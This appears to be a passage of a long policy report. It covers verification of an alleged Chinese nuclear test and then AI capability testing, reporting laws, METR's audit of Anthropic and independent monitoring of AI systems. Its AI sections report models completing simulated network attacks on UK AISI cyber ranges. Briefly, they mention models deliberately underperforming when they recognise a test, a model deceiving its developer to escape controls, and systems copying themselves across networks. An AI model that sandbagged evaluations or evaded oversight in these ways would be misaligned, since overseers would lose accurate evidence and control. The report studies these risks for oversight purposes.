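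The largest yield is the least plausible, because the factor of 70 came from a smaller test in salt, whereas China's known underground tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock. The yields in the middle of the table match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but that doesn't confirm the allegation, because anyone can reach such a figure by choosing a suitable decoupling factor. The magnitude alone can't show whether there was any decoupling, or any nuclear explosion.

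People's conclusions also depend on how likely they thought a test was beforehand. Suppose that 80% of small explosions, but only 20% of small earthquakes, produce a signal like the one recorded at Makanchi. Someone who started with a 10% chance that the event was an explosion should raise it to about 31%, while someone who started at 50% should raise it to 80%. Even if the event was an explosion, it might have been chemical rather than nuclear.

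China's activities give some grounds for suspicion apart from the signal. Satellite images show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nor, and Renny Babiarz, an analyst who has studied them, thinks two recent shafts are most likely for nuclear explosions. China is also expanding its arsenal from about 600 warheads towards a projected 1,000 by 2030. These are signs that China might want to test or be preparing to, but they are weak evidence of what happened on one afternoon in 2020.

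The public evidence therefore doesn't justify Yeaw's confidence or China's claim to have been cleared. The United States may have better evidence that it can't reveal. As with a disease outbreak, though, the state under suspicion probably holds the most useful evidence. China could help settle the question by releasing recordings from its own seismometers near the site. But *Nuclear Testing*, by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, reports that China denied the allegation without commenting on the two seismic events.

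### Why inspectors can't visit Lop Nor

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes. Any member state may request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. Inspectors can then search the area for aftershocks, radioactive gas, disturbed ground and other traces of an explosion. The National Research Council thought inspectors would have a good chance of finding evidence of a test above about 100 tonnes if they knew fairly precisely where to look and nobody obstructed them.

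Spring and Dodge doubt that inspections would work. They fear that a violator could lobby council members to delay or block the vote while the radioactive gas decayed. They say approval requires a two-thirds majority, but the treaty requires 30 of 51 votes, or about 59%, and gives the council only 96 hours to decide. A violator with enough allies could still block an inspection, but the deadline would make it hard to delay the decision for long.

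The bigger obstacle is that nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified (Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023), while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The United States, which made the accusation in the Lop Nor dispute, and China, which was accused, are therefore both among the states preventing inspections. In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was not currently seeking ratification.

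Even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow, an inspection of the 2020 event might find little. Argon-37, a gas that inspectors look for after a suspected underground test, loses half its radioactivity about every 35 days, so virtually none would remain after more than five years. Longer-lived debris would still be underground, but inspectors would have to know where to drill. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across in any direction, so one inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's locations.

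The CTBTO is nevertheless practising for when inspections become possible. On 10 October 2026 it began a six-week exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the teams had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. Similar exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

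States could also agree to voluntary checks without waiting for the treaty. Rusten suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could place standard neutron detectors at their former test sites. These would show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, even one far too small for seismometers to detect. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency publicly put forward this approach in 2023. It would make future activity at known sites much harder to misinterpret, though it would not resolve what happened in 2020, and a state could still test elsewhere. In September 2026 the Trump administration was holding quiet talks with China about China's nuclear arsenal, amid doubts over China's compliance with the test ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*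 (2026).

### The September 2026 experiment in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to learn more about the signals a decoupled explosion produces. Researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and released tracer substances and sampled for them. The NNSA says the researchers will use the data to check their models and improve the software used to detect nuclear tests.

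In 2012, the National Research Council had recommended more research of this kind because so few measurements existed. But chemical explosives release their energy from a much larger volume than a nuclear device does, which makes the results hard to apply to a nuclear test. Better models might help seismologists reinterpret the Makanchi recording, but they can't supply the recordings from other nearby stations that would help locate its source.

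When the NNSA announced the experiment, it described the 2020 event as a test that the United States had "determined" China conducted. Such experiments can arouse suspicion because seismometer readings can't distinguish a chemical explosion from a small nuclear one. Russia and others had already questioned American chemical explosions in Nevada in 2023 and 2024. If the United States invited foreign observers to bring their own radiation detectors, it could show other countries that the explosion was not nuclear and still collect the same data.

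## What AI capability tests have warned of: hacking and biology, 2025 and 2026

AI developers and government institutes have focused much of their testing on whether models can help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. In biology, companies added safeguards on ambiguous evidence, and it is still hard to tell whether those safeguards were needed. The evidence on hacking is much clearer. Before April 2026, no model had completed an attack on even a weakly defended practice network, but by December two models had completed an attack on a hardened one.

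### Biology: a small effect, then a precaution

In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether GPT-4 helped people more than the internet alone. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10.

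With GPT-4, the experts' average scores were 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. The students' scores were 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

Each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. If scores within each group had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.5 points, a difference between two groups would have to exceed about 1.4 points to be statistically significant, so the study would usually have failed to confirm a true gain of one point.

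Sixteen months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. The company said it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. In one of its trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take about 13 percentage points. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

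The difference in Anthropic's trial is too large to put down to chance, but someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to make a working weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a paper from the research organisation Active Site in early 2026, reports a trial that came closer to the real task. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with the internet alone. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a large advantage.

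In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months in both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. If the biology tasks measure the right thing, people can now probably get at least as much help with biology from GLM-5.2 as Claude Opus 4 offered in 2025, without Claude's safeguards.

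### Can a precaution under doubt be a false alarm?

Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might be able to give novices important help, not that an attack would happen. Better experiments could show that it gave no such help, which would make the warning a false alarm. A lack of attacks could not show this, because safeguards may have stopped them or nobody may have tried.

Adding safeguards could have been a good decision even if the alarm was false. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. By the cost-loss rule, they are worthwhile if the chance of that attack is above 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000. Filters also disrupt far fewer lives than the evacuation of Guadeloupe did, and a company can remove them in a day.

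"Cannot rule out" is a weak standard because it may never stop being true, as with the feared swine flu pandemic of 1976. A company that adds safeguards because it is unsure of the danger should therefore state what result would lead it to relax them. Active Site's trial would be a poor reason to do so, because so few people finished in either group, but a larger trial with current models could be a good one.

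### Hacking: two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

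OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, which suggested to AISI that the gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak, with no defensive tools | Hardened, with automated protection on the machines |
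| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability despite the small sample, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

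*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), citing the technical report, lists several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI ran the models without their safeguards against hacking. It had switched off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users.

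Other conditions worked against the models, which AISI notes could have achieved more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper. The test is good evidence that the models can defeat a fairly well-secured network by themselves when nobody is watching it, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a bank's network with a security team on duty. AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", its highest level for hacking.

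### Why the scores jumped

Going from no successes to a perfect record makes progress look more abrupt than it may have been. An attack with many steps fails if any one of them fails, so a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. If a model completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 98% per step it finishes 52% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time.

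A test with a wider range of tasks shows a more gradual rise. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, compares the same two generations on real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The average number of steps completed also rises more gradually than the share of finished attacks, which makes it a better early warning. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it.

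AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The length would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The tests correctly showed that hacking ability was growing, but the forecasts based on them underestimated how fast.

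### How testers come to notice late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model such delays mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that dangers can be ranked on one scale, y, and that testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level any test detects. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, which is higher where there are more good tests. They also assume that a test for a danger above the system's real level never detects anything.

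If r is the same everywhere, the chance that testers notice a system at level y has passed a threshold y* is

1 − e^(−r(y − y*)).

The chance of detection is zero when a system reaches the threshold, where y equals y*, and rises only as systems move further past it. With r = 0.5, the chance is 39% at one unit past the threshold and 90% at 4.6 units. If AI advances by half a unit a month, it takes about nine months after the crossing to reach a 90% chance of detection. Raising r to 2 reduces that delay to just over two months.

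Bova and colleagues call this delay "lag". The other failure is bias, meaning the average estimate is lower than the real danger. If r is constant, the shortfall is about 1/r, which is two units when r = 0.5 and half a unit when r = 2. Where there are no tests, r is zero, and the estimate stays at the top of the tested range while the real danger keeps rising.

AISI came close to this last situation. It wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. If a tester falls behind by half a unit a month, five months of building would leave it two and a half units behind. Models beat AISI's new range the first time AISI used it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that some are ready before anyone needs them.

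They trace lag and bias to two causes. Nobody knows how fast AI abilities will grow, so testers may prepare for the wrong level. Competition between developers can keep them from paying for good tests or acting on the results.

An important gap in the model is that its tests can miss a danger but never detect one that isn't there, so it cannot help testers decide how many false alarms to accept. Real tests can overstate danger, as may have happened because of the configuration error in Zero Energy. Abilities also don't all lie on one scale, since an AI system may be excellent at finding weaknesses in software and poor at laboratory biology.

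### The least a model can do

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but testers learn much less when it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because testers have no way to know that they have brought out its best performance.

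Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Similarly, in AISI's own tests in April, Claude Mythos Preview failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A later version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

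Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always appear in time, since one breakthrough may produce both the sign and the dangerous ability at once. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test.

They consider misuse easier to assess than the risk from a model acting on its own, because testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out an ability. A company can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safeguards. Once the weights are public, attackers have the same access and can keep trying for years, so a reassuring result on an open-weight model becomes less reliable over time.

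Their conclusion is right as a warning against treating a model's failure on a test as proof of safety, but a failure can still be informative. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having some ability. If the test detects the ability in 95% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If the test detects it in only 60%, the chance is still about 15%. Seismologists can estimate their network's detection rate because they have recordings of thousands of events. AI testers usually can't estimate theirs, so they don't know whether a failure leaves the chance nearer 2% or 15%.

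### Lead time from the open-weight gap

A company can monitor the users of a closed model, block dangerous requests and withdraw access, but it can do none of this with an open model once people have downloaded the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the time by which open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

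In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking, based on an index that combines many hacking tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests. The gap in general abilities may be shorter, since Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it at 93 days on 3 December.

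GPT-6 Astra already had a score in Epoch AI's index on 23 October. Counting from that date, the gap gives a rough latest date for an open-weight model of similar ability, and the time left to anyone who first learned of the danger from AISI's report of 1 December:

| Assumed gap | Similar open-weight model by | Time left after 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, all abilities) | Late January 2027 | About 8 weeks |
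| 4 months (AISI's lower figure) | Late February 2027 | About 12 weeks |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's lower figure) | Late April 2027 | About 20 weeks |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's upper figure) | Late May 2027 | About 25 weeks |

If Epoch AI's gap holds, defenders have about five or six months. But the gap measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, and open models could take longer to catch up after a large jump in closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 165. On 23 October, six and a half months later, the best open-weight score was still five points lower.

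The lead time could also be shorter than the table suggests. Someone could steal the weights of a closed model, and attackers already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

### What people did with the time

Developers restricted access and strengthened safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. In August, OpenAI expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level.

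In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare (Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The same month the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so the restriction may still have gained some time.

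Software makers released security updates at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of cheap and capable open models. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many organisations had evidently not used the time after the warning to adopt such practice.

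Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains that an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and loses little if it fails. A mistake in defence can shut down the company being defended, so a person has to approve each defensive action. The NCSC is building an automated defence system called Cyber Shield, but Chismon thinks such systems can't yet be relied on.

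A security update can help attackers if it takes too long to reach users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the updated version, and did so for six releases at about $1,000 each. For such flaws, the useful lead time is the interval between publishing a repair and delivering it, regardless of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

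Despite the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if its weights had become public in April. He considered GLM-5.3 equally capable and saw little harm more than a month after its release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs.

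His comparison has two weaknesses. GLM-5.3 scored below Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and it arrived after defenders had spent months repairing software, so a quiet September doesn't show what would have happened in April. But Lambert has a point about the people who predicted a disaster. AISI had claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and the attacks that the NCSC has reported since September fit that warning much better than they fit the predictions of disaster.

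## Who reports on AI capabilities: developers and outside evaluators

Anyone who doubts a claim about GLM-5.3 can download the model and test it. Outsiders can do less with a closed model, and they can't test an unreleased one. The developer is the hazard owner for these models, and until recently it could largely decide who saw evidence of their capabilities. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting. In 2026 Anthropic also let the evaluator METR study data about its unreleased models, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

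### What outsiders can find out

Once a developer sells access to a closed model, anyone can pay to test it on hacking, biology or any other subject. But if the model refuses to write an attack, the tester learns about its safeguards but little about its ability. Testers need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

Developers describe their training data only in general terms. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Anthropic credit for disclosing how it acquires data. Anthropic lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, conversations with users who agreed to this use, and material it generated itself. An outsider can't tell from this list whether a model was trained on tasks like those in a particular test.

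Unreleased models are a bigger gap, because developers use them for their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times.

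Delays also matter more as research speeds up. Suppose a company's staff use a model for three months before release, and outsiders then need a month to test it. The public would learn of a new ability four months late. If the pace of research has doubled, those four months contain as much progress as eight months did before.

Governments often depend on the developer's consent too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

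### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report on risks and incidents. A voluntary code of practice spells out how companies can comply with the EU's rules:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
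| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers of similar models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| Main reports on risk | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | A public safety framework | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office |
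| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The short deadlines mostly apply to harm that has already begun. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company whose new model breaks into a hardened practice network has found a precursor but has no incident to report. It can wait to report the finding until it releases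 the model or, if the finding affects the risk from internal use, until its next summary is due.

The EU requires one earlier report. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models itself, which gives it more power over developers than WHO has over states with an outbreak. But the EU's duties apply mainly to models on the market, so they provide little information about what a company is using internally.

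The penalties in California and the EU differ enough to affect whether a company complies. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by withholding a required report. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than that, so the fine alone would not outweigh the gain even if the company were certain to be caught. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum is $300 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of being caught and fined that amount were above about 3%. Lawsuits and lost trust may deter companies more than a Californian fine does.

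SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. This protection may matter more than the fine, because staff can know about an unreleased model long before anyone outside the company does.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk before, with much less information. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

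Anthropic gave METR far more information for the assessment published on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, METR examined training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It was therefore auditing the company's records, which is useful but depends on those records being complete.

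Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main calculation used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 to account for uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

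METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, though this was a subjective estimate. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research as a whole may not speed up that much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

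The published evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling. METR's confidence in the doubling rested partly on what it saw inside the company, so readers have to trust its judgement on that point.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low but thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

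The missing uncertainty mattered. Suppose the best estimate was 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's belief that its figure was too high, and that the error had a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be about a 25% chance that the true figure was above 2, the figure in Anthropic's own threshold. Few readers of the public version would have guessed that the chance was so high. However, the understatement probably did not hide an immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

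### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and said it made the cuts to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on that information. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

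On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. The company refused on 4 December. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne answered the same day in a letter under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the company's reasoning adds to concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

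There is a serious security argument for redaction, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing its methods could make the danger worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to slow down, and it would be odd for Anthropic to help its rivals speed up. But redaction also protects the company's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of it serves safety. Amodei has also proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which legislators would find hard to set or enforce without good evidence of the current speed.

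Confidentiality can also make a company more candid, since employees may speak more freely to an evaluator who won't publish everything they say. A company that has to publish every worrying result may prefer not to look for such results. According to PulseAugur's summary of an earlier METR note on disclosure, METR acknowledged this risk and suggested sharing different amounts of information with the public, outside researchers and governments.

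METR's own reviews give some support to this argument. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only the company's risk report, but redacted heavily when METR had seen much more. A rule that punished companies for redactions might lead them to show evaluators less.

None of this justifies showing the evidence to only one evaluator. METR protects such material with six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). A government could hold a second evaluator to similar rules and have it check METR's conclusions, which others now have to take on trust. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but one more small team would add little risk.

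A second evaluator would also help because METR depends on the companies it assesses. According to its home page, METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have provided access and tokens, meaning free or paid use of their models. METR still criticised Anthropic's reports twice in 2026, but a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can offer less access next time.

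### Evidence that does not depend on the developer

Several researchers have proposed ways to collect evidence more independently. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, centers on a US government office that would receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that people could use for good or harm. "Finders", such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report what they discovered. The office would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for power grids or biological security.

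The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This is cheap compared with the harm even one useful warning could prevent. But the plan relied partly on an executive order that required developers to report test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The proposal would provide direct evidence of capability, because a report would describe what a model had done in a test. But unlike an underground explosion, a model that passes a dangerous test inside a company produces no signal that a distant sensor could detect. The office would therefore hear about an unreleased model only from people who already had access to it, and Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that fears about trade secrets and legal liability could keep companies quiet. The proposal would mainly help by improving communication, since a hospital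 can't prepare for a new kind of attack that only the company knows about.

Open-source monitoring uses publicly available information about what AI systems do once people are using them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 traces that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. They rate conversations that users post online as practical to collect and valuable, because these can show a system deceiving people or ignoring instructions. Another promising sign is highly sophisticated methods used for a trivial goal, which could reveal an ability that nobody had reported.

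The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models. An AI agent usually has to send each step of its reasoning through one of them. But traffic volume indicates only how much computing is taking place, so a thousand agents writing advertisements could produce as much traffic as a thousand looking for software flaws.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that monitors could pursue their priorities without the developers' cooperation. But in their own table, they rate the chance of spotting a system that copies itself across networks as low unless regulators provide access. They also concede that many of the most revealing records, such as companies' internal logs, are private. Nobody has yet confirmed a real case on which to test the method. It may catch misbehaviour that laboratory tests missed, but it can't warn of a model that has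 not yet left the laboratory.

Chips and data centres leave more physical evidence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studies how states check each other's nuclear promises and asks whether similar methods could verify rules on training large AI models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the sites. For AI, states could declare the locations of their data centres, and inspectors could check that mechanisms built into the chips were accurately recording how the chips were used.

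Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few attempts at serious cheating are known and an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail, as inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Hidden data centres would pose the same problem for AI.

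Secrecy would also be an obstacle, because companies would fear that inspectors might steal their data or software. Baker argues that states accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors would still need ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and Baker considers developing these one of the main preparations for a treaty.

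Even a perfect count of chips would measure computing power, not what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10^25. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold to catch the same ability. They could also have missed the change at Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause.

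Inspectors could still use chip monitoring to find out where a large training run was under way, and therefore where to require a capability test. One of Baker's example rules would stop the training of a large model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test. The chips could show that the run was taking place, but someone would need access to the model to test whether it had reached that level.

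## Natural hazards, human-made hazards and where the analogy breaks

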